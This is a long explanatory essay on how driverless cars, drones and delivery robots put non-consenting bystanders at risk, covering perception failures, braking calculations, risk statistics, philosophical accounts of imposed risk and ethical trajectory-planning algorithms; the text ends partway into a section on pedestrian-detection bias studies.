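# Protecting bystanders who never consented to an AI system's deployment

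## Who bystanders are and how a driverless car can harm them

A driverless car has an automated driving system, which is hardware and software that does all the driving without a human driver under set conditions, such as on certain streets or in certain weather. Companies run these cars as taxis on public streets, where they pass many people uninvolved in the trip. A bystander is a person who bears part of a system's risk without being its user, passenger or operator. On the road, bystanders are mainly pedestrians and cyclists, including children and wheelchair users.

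For a driverless taxi, the user is whoever ordered the ride, the passengers are the people inside, and the operator is the company that runs the car, along with any staff who watch over it. Drivers of other cars are bystanders only in a loose sense, at best. They have no part in the taxi's trip, and *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethical Tension Between Occupant and Non-Occupant Safety* (Borenstein, Herkert and Miller, 2019) groups them with pedestrians as people outside the vehicle. But they have a steel body, belts and airbags to protect them, and their own driving puts others at risk.

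Official statistics use the term "vulnerable road user" for a road user without a vehicle body around them. The British Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain* (2024) applies it to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Countries differ on whether wheelchair users count as pedestrians. Transport Scotland's *Casualties by mode of transport* includes the occupants of wheelchairs and prams among pedestrians. *Pedestrians* (2026), a fact sheet from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, instead puts wheelchair users under "personal conveyances", along with skateboards and baby strollers. In that category 271 people died in 2024, 123 of them on mobility aids. Any comparison that uses the US pedestrian count therefore leaves out wheelchair users.

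### Who gets the trip and who gets the risk

A pedestrian on a crossing gets neither the passenger's ride nor the company's fare, though she may benefit in the long run if driverless cars turn out to hit fewer people than human drivers do.

Borenstein and colleagues worry about how this split affects design. They quote a Mercedes-Benz manager, Christoph von Hugo, who said of a car that can be sure of saving only one person, "Save the one in the car." Passengers are the likely customers, and a car can collect data about them more easily, so a manufacturer has commercial reasons to keep improving their protection and to neglect the people outside. This argument about incentives does not establish how any particular car behaves. Borenstein and colleagues also discuss a proposal that cyclists carry electronic devices so that automated cars can locate them. Cyclists would then have to buy, wear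 and maintain equipment to protect themselves from other people's vehicles, and those without it might be worse off than before if designers came to rely on it.

The physical danger also runs mostly one way. Among the other road users who died in collisions with cars in Great Britain in 2023, the Department for Transport found that 44% were pedestrians or cyclists and 34% were occupants of other cars. Collisions with cyclists killed four other road users that year, and collisions with pedestrians killed five. (These figures leave out crashes with more than two vehicles, where the records do not show who hit whom.)

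*Mutual Benefit* (2024), which argues for making companies share their test data with the public, says that riders can give informed consent before they get into a driverless car, but that it is unfeasible to get that consent from everyone a test car might meet on public streets. People on the pavement don't know which cars will come past, and no one asks for their consent. Their only sure way to refuse is to stay off the street, which for most people means giving up work, school and shopping.

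### From sensor to brake

Suppose a man with a shopping trolley steps off the kerb between two junctions at night as a driverless car approaches at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h, or 31 mph). The car will stop for him only if several pieces of equipment and software work.

Cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, first collect data about the street. This step, called sensing, fails if a parked van hides the man or if darkness leaves too little signal. Detection software then marks places in the data that seem to contain an object. It can miss the man (a false negative) or mark an object where there is none (a false positive).

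Classification gives each detected object a label such as "pedestrian", "cyclist" or "vehicle". It may label the man a fixed object because of the trolley in front of him, and the rest of the software will then expect him to stay still. Tracking links detections across frames into a single moving object with a position and a speed. If the link breaks, the software loses the record of his movement and has to estimate his speed again.

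Prediction estimates where the bystander will be over the next few seconds. It can go wrong even when the car has tracked him accurately, for example by forecasting that he will wait for the car to pass. Geffen, writing for the British charity Cycling UK in *Self-driving vehicles*, points out that people on the road settle who goes first partly by eye contact and hand signals. These are hard to infer from positions and speeds alone.

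Planning sets the car's path and speed. A planner can leave too small a gap or pass a row of parked vans too fast. A less obvious fault is that recent planning methods calculate risk only from the automated car's own perspective, and lowering that risk may raise the risk for other road users, according to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026).

Last, the brakes have to carry out the plan, and they can act too late, or the tyres can lack grip on a wet road. The brakes may also never receive the command. In March 2018 a test car belonging to Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had determined 1.3 seconds before impact that emergency braking was needed. Uber had disabled emergency braking while the car was under computer control, to avoid erratic driving, and relied on the employee at the wheel to step in.

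### When a missed detection becomes a collision

A camera delivers many frames each second, and one missed frame usually changes little. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, measure a miss by the braking it makes necessary. For a person who is crossing, and so has no speed along the car's direction of travel, their equations reduce to:

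a = v² / (2 × (R − v × t))

Here v is the car's speed, R the distance to the person, t the delay before the brakes act, and a the deceleration that just stops the car in time. The car covers v × t before it starts to slow, and has the remaining distance in which to stop. With their delay of 0.3 seconds, a speed of 14 metres per second and ten frames a second, the man with the trolley produces these values:

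| Distance when software first detects him | Frames missed since 50 m | Braking required |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0 | 2.1 m/s² |
| 30 m | about 14 | 3.8 m/s² |
| 20 m | about 21 | 6.2 m/s² |
| 14 m | about 26 | 10.0 m/s² |

Kaul and colleagues take 10 m/s² as the limit of emergency braking on a surface with good grip. Missing one frame at 50 metres raises the required deceleration from 2.14 to 2.21 m/s², a difference no passenger would notice. Missing one at 15 metres raises it past the limit, so the brakes alone can no longer prevent the collision.

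The software tracks objects across short gaps in detection by keeping them in memory for a while. If a gap lasts longer, the software drops the object and plans as if the road were clear. Tracking also doesn't help when the software has never detected a person.

This is why a detector's miss rate, the share of people in test images that it fails to find, does not translate directly into a collision rate. On two public collections of recorded drives, Kaul and colleagues found that 65% to 93% of perception errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. They chose those thresholds themselves, and a recorded drive cannot show how a car would have reacted, but the range suggests that most errors do no harm. The rest can be dangerous. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a street scene in which the software found five of nine objects.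 All five detections were real, so its precision was 100%. One of the four objects it missed was a cyclist whom the car was in danger of hitting, and the paper's proposed safety score for the whole scene was zero.

The harm from a perception failure also depends on where the car is and how fast it is going. In the model in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), the same probability of failure does more damage on open road than at an intersection when the car is driving fast, and the reverse is true when it is driving slowly. To make the system as a whole safer, the study recommends that developers first improve fast, free driving, such as on motorways. But hardly anyone walks on a motorway, so a developer who followed this advice would start where there are the fewest bystanders.

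A car can also hit someone it detects immediately. If a man steps out from behind a van 10 metres ahead and the software detects him in the first frame, a car travelling at 14 metres per second would need to brake at 17 m/s², which it cannot do. At 8 metres per second, it would need to brake at only 4.2 m/s². Whether the car can stop in time therefore depends on the speed the planner chose for passing the van, before the man was visible. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the same pattern in tests with other vehicles, where tracking and forecasting work but the planning module fails.

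Designers could make the software respond to fainter evidence of a person, but it would then brake more often when nothing is there. In one recording, Kaul and colleagues found a phantom object that persisted for 19 seconds, long enough to require the car to slow needlessly by 26 km/h. This technical setting, like Uber's cruder choice in Tempe, divides the risk between passengers, who are subjected to needless braking, and bystanders, who are endangered when the software misses them.

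### How to express the risk

The basic measures are easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose a fleet of driverless taxis drives 10 million miles a year in a town of 100,000 people and injures six pedestrians.

Collective risk is the expected number of people harmed among everyone exposed, here an estimated six a year. Individual risk is the chance that a particular person is harmed, here also measured over a year. The average individual risk across the town is 6 in 100,000, but almost nobody may face that exact risk. If 5,000 people walk in the centre every day and suffer four of the six injuries, their risk is 80 in 100,000, while everyone else's is about 2 in 100,000.

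A rate of harm is the amount of harm divided by exposure, which is the amount of contact with the hazard. If exposure is measured in vehicle miles, the taxis injure 0.6 pedestrians per million miles. Suppose human drivers in the same places injure an estimated one pedestrian per million miles. This estimate is the human benchmark. The rate ratio is the system's rate divided by the benchmark, which here is 0.6. A ratio below 1 means the system causes less harm than human drivers for the same exposure.

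But six is a small enough count that a lucky year could produce it. A confidence interval is the range of values that are plausible given the data, usually at the 95% level. If injuries occur independently and at a steady rate, a count of six is compatible with a true average of 2.2 to 13.1 a year. Human drivers would have injured ten people over the same distance, so the interval for the rate ratio runs from 0.22 to 1.31. The taxis may be far safer than human drivers or somewhat more dangerous. Sixty injuries over ten times the mileage would narrow the interval to between 0.46 and 0.77, which rules out a ratio of 1. These calculations also assume that the human injury rate is known exactly, which is never true in practice.

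The choice of exposure measure can reverse the result of a comparison between driverless taxis and human drivers. Suppose the taxis injure six people in a year and human drivers injure ten over the same mileage. Per mile, the taxis' injury rate is 0.6 times the human drivers' rate. But suppose the taxis work mostly late at night, so people cross in front of them 2 million times that year, against 5 million times for the human drivers. The taxis then injure three people per million crossings and the human drivers two, which makes the taxis' rate 1.5 times the human drivers' rate.

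Real statistics have this problem as well. The Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report* (2025) gives 26.4 pedestrian deaths per billion miles walked in 2024, and 2.7 car occupant deaths per billion vehicle miles. The rate for walking is about ten times as high per mile, but a mile on foot takes much longer. At assumed speeds of 3 mph for walking and 30 mph for driving, both rates come to roughly 80 deaths per billion hours of walking or driving.

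### The risk that people already bear

In the United States, NHTSA counted 7,080 pedestrians killed in traffic crashes in 2024, and its *Bicyclists and Other Cyclists* (2026) reports 1,103 cyclists killed, including riders of electric bicycles. Together they made up about a fifth of the 39,254 road deaths that year. GHSA (2026), the association of state highway safety offices, projects 6,732 pedestrian deaths for 2025, a fall of 7%.

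In Great Britain, 364 pedestrians and 79 cyclists died in 2025, out of 1,538 road deaths, according to final transport department figures reported by the cycling news site road.cc. In 2024, 409 pedestrians and 82 cyclists died.

US pedestrian deaths amount to 2.08 per 100,000 people a year, an average individual risk of about 1 in 48,000. The rate ranges from 1.20 in New York City to 8.21 in Albuquerque. Human drivers cause almost all of this risk, some of it through faults that software does not share. In 15% of fatal pedestrian crashes, for example, a driver was over the usual legal alcohol limit. Other circumstances are hard for software too. Of the pedestrians killed, 76% died in the dark and 73% away from intersections, much like the man with the trolley.

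Total road deaths could fall while bystanders became less safe. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) gives a hypothetical case in which road deaths halve but pedestrian deaths double. With the US figures for 2024, total deaths would drop to 19,627 and pedestrian deaths would rise to 14,160, while deaths among everyone else would fall from 32,174 to 5,467. This is a risk transfer, a change that lowers risk for some people and raises it for others. Geffen fears a milder form, because software may learn to avoid other vehicles well before it can anticipate people on foot or on bicycles. Pedestrians and cyclists need their own rate ratio because a fall in total deaths could hide such a transfer.

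### Drones and delivery robots

Drones and pavement delivery robots also pose a risk to people who did not order anything and cannot easily avoid them. Because these machines usually carry no passengers, bystanders bear most of the risk of injury, and their safety does not have to be weighed against that of anyone on board.

Driverless cars, drones and delivery robots can harm bystanders in different ways. When a car's software is uncertain, the car can often slow down or stop. A drone still has to come down somewhere, and if it loses power it may fall on someone who never noticed it. The risk depends more on how many people are beneath the flight path and how much shelter they have than on the miles flown. A delivery robot is slow and light compared with a car, but it shares the pavement with people who walk there to be away from traffic. It can trip them, and it can still endanger people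 when it stops, since a robot that halts on a narrow pavement may force a wheelchair user into the road.

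## Ethical arguments about imposing risk without consent

Every car journey exposes strangers to a small risk they never agreed to. If each of them has a right against this, a driver needs permission from everyone along the route, so ordinary driving, which goes ahead without it, is wrong. Bhargava and Berkey note in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* that most philosophers would reject a theory of risk that forbade driving, however plausible it was otherwise.

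The obvious alternative is a pure cost-benefit view, on which a risk is acceptable if the expected gains exceed the expected losses, whoever gets them. This view permits driving, but it doesn't protect anyone whose loss is outweighed by other people's combined gains. Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, imagines a driver who must either risk permanently damaging a cyclist's arm or set off a rock slide that will destroy a thousand parked cars and hurt nobody. If losses simply add up, destroying enough cars would be worse than risking the arm. Kauppinen thinks the driver should set off the rock slide.

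Consent can mean several things in this debate. Actual consent is given by the person at risk. Hypothetical consent is what she would agree to if asked under fair conditions. Collective consent comes from a group, for example through a vote, and binds members who disagree. People tolerate larger risks when they choose them, as the engineer Chauncey Starr argued in 1969, but a bystander has not chosen the risk she faces. So any defence of putting her at risk has to rest on hypothetical or collective consent, or on something other than consent.

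Like driverless cars, human drivers impose a risk to which pedestrians never explicitly consented, as Menon and Alexander point out in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*. But a human driver reacts in the moment, while a company can decide in advance how much room thousands of cars will leave a cyclist.

Bhargava and Berkey argue that driving is permissible only because people have no safer way to get the same benefits. In their view, if driverless cars become as available, affordable and useful as ordinary ones while endangering others less, driving an ordinary car will be wrong for the same reason that driving drunk is. They would count even 5% or 10% more risk, across a large population, as a significant difference. By the same reasoning, a company with two versions of its software that cost the same and serve passengers equally well must use the one that endangers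 others less. This reasoning does not settle a choice between versions that endanger different people.

### Fewer injuries, but more injured cyclists

Suppose traffic injures 100 people a year in a town of 100,000, and 10 of them are cyclists. Driverless cars then replace most human drivers. Injuries fall to 60, but 15 of the injured are now cyclists. A more cautious version of the software would brake earlier for cyclists, but the remaining human drivers would rear-end the driverless cars more often. With that version, 63 people would be injured, 10 of them cyclists.

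We assume that all the injuries are equally serious, that 2,500 residents cycle and share the cycling injuries equally, and that everyone, including cyclists, shares the other injuries equally.

| | Human drivers | Driverless cars | Cautious version |
|---|---|---|---|
| All injuries | 100 | 60 | 63 |
| Injuries to cyclists | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Yearly risk for a resident who does not cycle | 90 in 100,000 | 45 in 100,000 | 53 in 100,000 |
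| Yearly risk for a cyclist | 490 in 100,000 | 645 in 100,000 | 453 in 100,000 |

A strict right against risk without consent forbids all three kinds of traffic. If we only count injuries, the ordinary driverless cars are the best of the three, because they injure 60 people and the cautious version injures 63.

The injury counts alone do not show whether anyone is worse off. If 20,000 residents cycled instead of 2,500, the driverless cars would lower a cyclist's yearly injury risk from 140 to 120 in 100,000, because she would gain more safety as a pedestrian and passenger than she would lose on the bicycle. With fewer than about 11,100 cyclists, the fleet would make the average cyclist less safe.

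### Paying for the risk

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), starts from strong individual rights, which makes imposed risk a hard problem for him. He asks how likely an act must be to violate someone's rights before the risk itself counts as a violation, and finds no principled place to draw the line. He then considers forbidding a risky act, allowing it if the person who does it compensates anyone harmed, or allowing it if that person compensates everyone exposed to the risk.

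In the town, the company could be allowed to run its driverless cars if it compensated the cyclists who were injured, or if it paid all 2,500 cyclists for their extra risk. If an injury costs £50,000, each cyclist would receive £100 a year for an extra risk of 2 in 1,000. The total would be £250,000, which is also the cost of five injuries. Paying everyone has a practical advantage, because nobody can tell which five of the 15 injured cyclists would have avoided injury if humans had been driving.

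Nozick himself gives reasons to doubt that payment can always replace consent. People may live in fear of an injury even if they know they will be compensated for it. If compensation only covers the loss, whoever imposed the risk keeps all the profit, whereas a person who could refuse would have bargained for a share. And nobody can compensate a cyclist whom a car has killed. Appealing to hypothetical consent does not help either, because the negotiation that would have revealed the cyclist's price never took place.

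In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), the legal scholar George Fletcher argues that liability should depend on whether people impose similar risks on each other. Two aircraft flying near each other create a reciprocal risk of collision, but an aircraft endangers the people beneath it without facing a similar risk from them. Fletcher would let victims of such one-sided risks recover damages without having to prove carelessness. When the risk is reciprocal, he would let victims recover only if someone created more danger than is normal for the activity.

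This test determines who pays for injuries and does not forbid the activity. Under it, the company may run driverless cars in the town but must compensate the cyclists they injure, since a bicycle poses little danger to a car's passengers. The 45 injuries avoided elsewhere do not reduce what the company owes them. The test does not require consent of any kind, because it depends on how much risk people impose on one another. Its weakness is that the result can depend on the period over which that risk is measured. The risk is clearly not reciprocal for a cyclist who never drives. But one who drives at weekends imposes on others some of the risk that she bears on weekdays, and it is unclear whether this makes the risk reciprocal.

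### A practice that benefits the person at risk

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds that everyone has a presumptive right not to be exposed to risk by others. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he concludes that others may override this right only if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Ordinary driving can meet this condition, because drivers endanger one another but may all be better off than if none of them could drive.

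Whether the fleet passes depends on what counts as the system. If the system is road traffic as a whole, compared with a town that has no motor vehicles, cyclists probably gain overall from ambulances and deliveries, even at 15 injuries a year. If it is the driverless fleet, compared with the human drivers it replaces, a cyclist's risk rises by about a third, and the fleet fails unless she gets something else in return, such as a protected cycle lane. The narrower reading seems better, because almost any change to traffic would pass on the wider one. The cautious version lowers everyone's risk, so there is a good case that it passes on both readings.

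In *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006), Hansson argues that individual consent suits a patient deciding about her own treatment, but would give every member of the public a veto over decisions that affect many people. His own condition is that the system works to the bystander's advantage, which an outsider can check without asking what she would agree to. The drawback is that somebody else then judges what is to her advantage. Nozick had already argued against the idea that benefits can replace agreement. In his example, a resident who enjoys the programmes on a public-address system set up by her neighbours is not thereby obliged to take a turn at running it.

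### Reasons to object, and lost options

Contractualists judge a rule by whether anyone could reasonably reject it. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon compares individuals' objections one at a time, so a thousand small complaints cannot together outweigh one serious complaint. Driving is still permitted, because a rule against all risk would restrict everyone's life so much that people could reasonably reject it. People can instead demand reasonable care from each other. As Kauppinen explains, Scanlon also thinks that a person has a weaker complaint if she had fair warning and a real chance to avoid the danger, but a bystander on a public street often has neither.

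Contractualists disagree about whether to compare people's complaints before or after the injuries happen. If they compare them afterwards, a cyclist injured under one policy has no stronger complaint than a passenger injured under another. Scanlon lets the number of people injured break such ties, which favours the driverless cars with 60 injuries. Others, including Johann Frick in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), compare each person's prospects beforehand. Each cyclist's risk of injury rises by 155 in 100,000 so that each other resident's can fall by 45 in 100,000. Her complaint is more than three times as strong as theirs, so she can reject the plan, even though the town would then have 40 more injuries a year than under the plan. If the cautious version is available, her objection no longer rules out driverless cars, and adopting that version instead of the ordinary one raises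 the other residents' risk by only 8 in 100,000.

Contractualist justification is not consent in the usual sense. A cyclist's objection fails if her reasons are weak, however angry she is, and one cyclist's happy agreement doesn't settle the matter for the rest. Ronald Dworkin made the general point in the 1970s when he wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". A company can use contractualism to work out what it owes the cyclists, but not to show that they have accepted anything.

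In *Imposing Risk* (2017), John Oberdiek argues that a risk that never turns into harm still removes safe options, and that this is what is wrong with it. Someone who hides traps in a field narrows the choices of a person who walks across it, even if she happens to miss them all. By this reasoning, the driverless cars take safe options from all 2,500 cyclists, not only from the additional five they injure. Critics may reply that a person loses nothing from a risk that she never learns of and that never harms her. This reply is less convincing for road risks, because parents who hear that cycling has become more dangerous may stop their children from riding to school, a loss that injury figures would not include.

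Oberdiek still needs a way to tell which risks people may impose, since almost everything they do closes off somebody's options, so he turns to contractualist reasoning. His verdict on the town therefore depends on how one compares the cyclists' complaints with everyone else's. His account does explain why hypothetical consent seems a poor substitute, because it cannot give a cyclist back a safe route. A real vote would not do so either, and with 2,500 cyclists in a town of 100,000 she would probably lose it, but she would at least have a say in which routes to give up.

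### Three positions on driverless cars

Kauppinen first considers who created the danger. In one case, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall in front of a truck. The driver cannot stop, and can avoid them only by steering into a man on the footpath. Kauppinen thinks the driver should not steer into him, even though more people will die, because the students' recklessness forced the choice. But if the three were marathon runners sent onto a road open to traffic by misleading signs, Kauppinen thinks the driver should steer towards the man.

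A person is liable in Kauppinen's sense if she voluntarily did something that she could have known was risky and had a reasonable alternative. Harm that falls on a liable person does not wrong her, even if she does not deserve it. Kauppinen gives the example of a man whose well-maintained driverless car goes out of control near a sunbather in a park. He argues that the programmer should by default direct the danger towards the man, because the man chose to travel in a way that endangers others and the sunbather did not. Germany's ethics commission adopted a related rule in 2017, that people who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice those who are uninvolved. Because the man's responsibility is slight, Kauppinen suggests that the car might choose at random, with perhaps a four-in-five chance of endangering him.

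The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin have argued that a man whose self-driving car hits a bystander did the same as other users and was merely unlucky. Kauppinen answers that bad luck clears him of blame but not of liability. That answer works better for a private owner than for a taxi passenger. A taxi company chooses the software and earns the fare but has nobody in the car, and Menon and Alexander observe that developers take on great ethical responsibility without facing the danger themselves. Shifting risk from pedestrians to passengers therefore puts neither the company nor the developers at risk. A blind passenger with no other way to reach a hospital may also lack the reasonable alternative that liability requires.

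Kauppinen writes about single emergencies, but his view suggests that it matters how many of the 45 other people spared by the driverless cars in the town are pedestrians. If 20 are, people outside the vehicles suffer 15 fewer injuries overall. If all 45 are drivers and passengers, the change moves harm onto people who did little to create it. Kauppinen would still accept some violations of rights if they were rare enough and the benefits large enough. He also suggests that human drivers could take over where collisions with people are likely, but this is impossible in a taxi with no one in the driver's seat.

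Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, argues that companies should spread road risks equally among everyone motor vehicles might harm, unless there is a compelling moral reason not to. His main worry is that wealthier people will buy driverless cars that protect their occupants at the expense of people in ordinary ones. He gives reducing total harm priority over equality, even if some people do not benefit from the reduction. He expects the two aims to conflict rarely, because people generally can't predict which position they will occupy in a future collision.

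That is roughly true of two motorists, but a cyclist knows she will be the one on the bicycle. Berkey partly allows for this. Because pedestrians and cyclists impose little or no risk, he suggests that vehicle occupants should bear a larger share, and that it may be wrong for a car to swerve into one pedestrian even to save several occupants. On his view, 60 injuries are clearly better than 100. When the choice is between 60 and 63, his view gives reasons for both, since total harm favours the ordinary version and the cyclists' special claim favours the cautious one.

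Berkey argues that each company has a duty not to be the first to sell cars that systematically prioritize their occupants, but that once one company has done so, the others are probably permitted to follow. This duty would then protect bystanders only until the first company violates it.

Menon and Alexander do not choose between principles. They want developers to declare theirs in a form that others can challenge. Engineers already write safety cases, which are structured arguments that support claims about a system with evidence. Menon and Alexander add an ethics assurance case, in which a developer must show that it has:

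- specified the ethics behind the car's behaviour, and checked them against local law and social norms;
- set out, in a "risk profile", which risks it has traded for which;
- built the car to match that profile;
- looked for later changes in behaviour that conflict with it.

They think this is necessary because British law requires a developer to make the total risk as low as reasonably practicable, and several designs can meet that standard while endangering different people.

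A developer that puts passengers ahead of pedestrians should tell both groups, because people cannot give informed consent to a trade-off they do not know about. But the template includes no claim that anyone has consented, and it treats public consultation only as possible evidence that the developer has specified its ethics adequately. In the town, the company would have to publish the increase in cyclists' risk and deal with their objections, but it would not need their agreement. It also could not describe the plan as fair under either of the two profiles that Menon and Alexander take from earlier work. The first aims to reduce every risk by the same amount, but the cyclists' risk rises. Under the second, the goal is to bring every risk to the same level, but a cyclist's risk goes from about 5 times that of other residents to 14 times.

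### From principles to a formula

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023) turns several of these principles into software. It extends Geisslinger (2021), which had already put total risk, equal treatment and priority for the worst-off into a cost function. The software generates many possible paths for the car, estimates the risk each one poses to each road user, and sets aside those that are too dangerous. It then follows the path with the lowest cost and repeats the process a moment later.

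A person's risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm depends on how abruptly the collision changes that person's speed:

Δv = m₂ / (m₁ + m₂) × √(v₁² + v₂² − 2 × v₁ × v₂ × cos α)

Here m₁ and v₁ are the mass and speed of the person and any vehicle she is using, m₂ and v₂ are those of the other party, and α is the angle between their directions. If a 1,500 kg car at 10 metres per second hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with her bicycle and is crossing at 5 metres per second, her speed changes by about 10.5 metres per second and the car's by 0.6. The model also treats vulnerable road users separately, using American crash data, but ignores age and sex.

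Four terms then make up the risk cost of a path:

- Total risk is the average risk across all road users.
- Equality is the average difference in risk between each pair of them.
- The worst-off term is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely.
- Responsibility subtracts part of the risk to people who caused the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule.

A planner that used only the first term would do pure cost-benefit analysis. The example below uses invented risks, in millionths, to show what the second term changes. The car is about to overtake a cyclist. The worst possible harm is the same on every path and nobody has broken a rule, so the terms for those two factors don't affect the choice.

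| | Pass close | Pass wide | Endanger everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to passenger | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Risk to cyclist | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| Risk to oncoming driver | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| Average risk | 40 | 43 | 100 |
| Average difference | 60 | 7 | 0 |
| Cost with equal weights | 100 | 50 | 100 |

Minimizing average risk alone would send the car close to the cyclist, because the average is slightly lower on that path. Adding equality to the formula makes the car pass wide. But the path in the last column exposes two people to ten times the risk they face when the car passes close and helps nobody, yet the formula scores the two paths the same. Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection. Berkey avoids it by ranking total harm above equality, which a weighted sum does not do.

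The maximum acceptable risk is instead a limit on each path. If it were 80 millionths, the close pass would exceed it, and the car could use that path only if no better kind of path were available. This resembles a right that takes effect above a certain level of risk, which is how someone might try to answer Nozick's question about where to draw the line. Geisslinger and colleagues do not propose a number, however, and their limit gives way in an emergency, when bystanders most need protection.

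The responsibility term draws on Kauppinen, but it can work against bystanders. Geisslinger and colleagues want to discourage pedestrians from stepping out because they know the car will stop. They admit that software cannot easily distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for his life. A small child who runs into the road breaks a rule without being morally responsible. The formula partly offsets this by assigning heavy vehicles some responsibility simply for the danger they bring. The preprint's equation also contains an error, because it averages the total risk but not the amount it subtracts. With three road users, the planner would prefer paths that endanger anyone whose responsibility exceeds one third, which is the opposite of the stated intention.

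### How the planners performed in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner through 2,000 simulated traffic scenes, some recorded from real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a "selfish" planner that minimised only the risk to its own car and a standard planner that ignored risk. The other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so the responsibility term was disabled.

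Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the risks to vulnerable road users were clearly lower with the ethical planner than with the selfish one, while the risks to the car itself were similar. Vulnerable road users still bore more risk than the car, because a collision hurts them more. The ethical planner was minimising risk as estimated by the same model that produced these figures, so its good score is not surprising. The simulated collisions are a more independent test, and in those the two planners caused similar harm to vulnerable road users. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the gap between the estimated risks and the collision results to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of collisions.

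The formula adds up risks only for road users the car has detected. If the detector misses a cyclist, she does not appear in the average, the comparison of pairs or the worst case, so no choice of weights can protect her. The tests did not cover missed detections, because the only uncertainty they included was where other road users would go next.

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner in the same journal, in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, they objected that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that these principles can directly oppose each other, as counting and equality do in the case of the close pass.

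*Considering Perspectives* criticises planners, including the 2023 planner, for seeing risk only from the car's position. This criticism is too strong on harm, because the 2023 planner does assign different harm to a cyclist and a car in the same collision. It is better on uncertainty, because the car may have a clear view of a driver while in that driver's blind spot, so a manoeuvre that looks safe from the car may surprise the driver. The study therefore tested a planner that could minimise the car's own risk, everyone else's, or both. It ran each of 683 scenes seven times to cover different levels of uncertainty.

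Compared with the selfish setting, minimising both the car's own risk and other people's raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. Minimising only other people's risk did worst overall, because it put the car in much more danger without consistently making the others much safer. This suggests that protecting bystanders does not require such a trade-off. These are again modelled risks, and 547 of the scenes were variations on one T-junction. In the scenes the study describes, the planner had to avoid other vehicles, so the percentages may not apply to pedestrians or cyclists.

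Li and Okhrin's *Learning to Drive Ethically* (2025) included pedestrians and cyclists. They trained driving software by trial and error on traffic recorded in six American cities, with the aim of keeping a risk score within a limit. The score used the 2023 planner's terms for total risk, equality and worst harm. Dangerous moments are rare in ordinary traffic, so the training replayed them more often. Li and Okhrin report lower ethical risk than the comparison methods produced, with no loss of driving performance.

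The setting was forgiving, however, because the software received perfect information about everyone around it and predicted pedestrians' movements from the paths they later took, with some random error added. Li and Okhrin also gave vulnerable road users no extra weight in the ethical cost, although they note that a developer could add it. In the separate reward for ordinary driving, the software lost 15 points for hitting a pedestrian or leaving the road, and 10 for hitting a vehicle.

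Responsibility remains the hardest principle to test. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) proposes measuring it by how much one road user's movement reduces the moves available to another, which resembles Oberdiek's idea of lost options. The calculations are still too slow to use in a moving car. The measure also identifies who caused a situation rather than who is liable for it, and Kauppinen's lost marathon runners caused their situation without being liable for it.

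Somebody also has to choose the weights. Geisslinger and colleagues gave every principle the same weight in their tests, but say the real values should come from a social consensus among all road users. That would be a form of collective consent if bystanders took part. But they also favour letting users choose, and plan to study users' preferences next. Kauppinen would let a car's owner choose settings that put her own life at greater risk, but not settings that save her life by endangering an innocent person.

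## Experiments on pedestrian-detection software

A planner cannot protect people the software has not detected, so it matters whether detectors miss some groups, such as children, more often than others. Since 2019, researchers have looked for such differences by running detectors on images in which annotators have marked the pedestrians and counting how many pedestrians in each group the detectors miss.

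### How researchers score a detector

Annotators draw a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each person in an image. The detector draws its own boxes, and researchers measure how well a pair of boxes match by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. Suppose the annotator's box is 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the overlap is 60%. Most tests require 50% and would count this person as found, but a stricter test that requires 75% would count her as missed even though the software clearly detected her.

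The detector also gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the developer discards boxes that score below some threshold. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested YOLOv12-S, a small general-purpose detector, at different thresholds. It missed 6% of pedestrians with every box kept, 20% at a threshold of 0.25, 31% at 0.5 and 62% at 0.75. A lower threshold finds more people but causes more needless braking.

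Researchers then calculate the miss rate, the share of people the detector fails to find, for each group. The gap between two groups is the difference between their miss rates, in percentage points. Some studies instead report average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that falls both when a detector misses people and when it mistakes other things for people.

### The first tests by skin tone, age and gender

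Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, used BDD100K, a large collection of driving images from New York and the San Francisco area. They sorted people into lighter and darker skin tones with a scale that doctors use to predict sunburn. Annotators could not label small figures consistently, so they kept only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels, which left 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people in the main test set.

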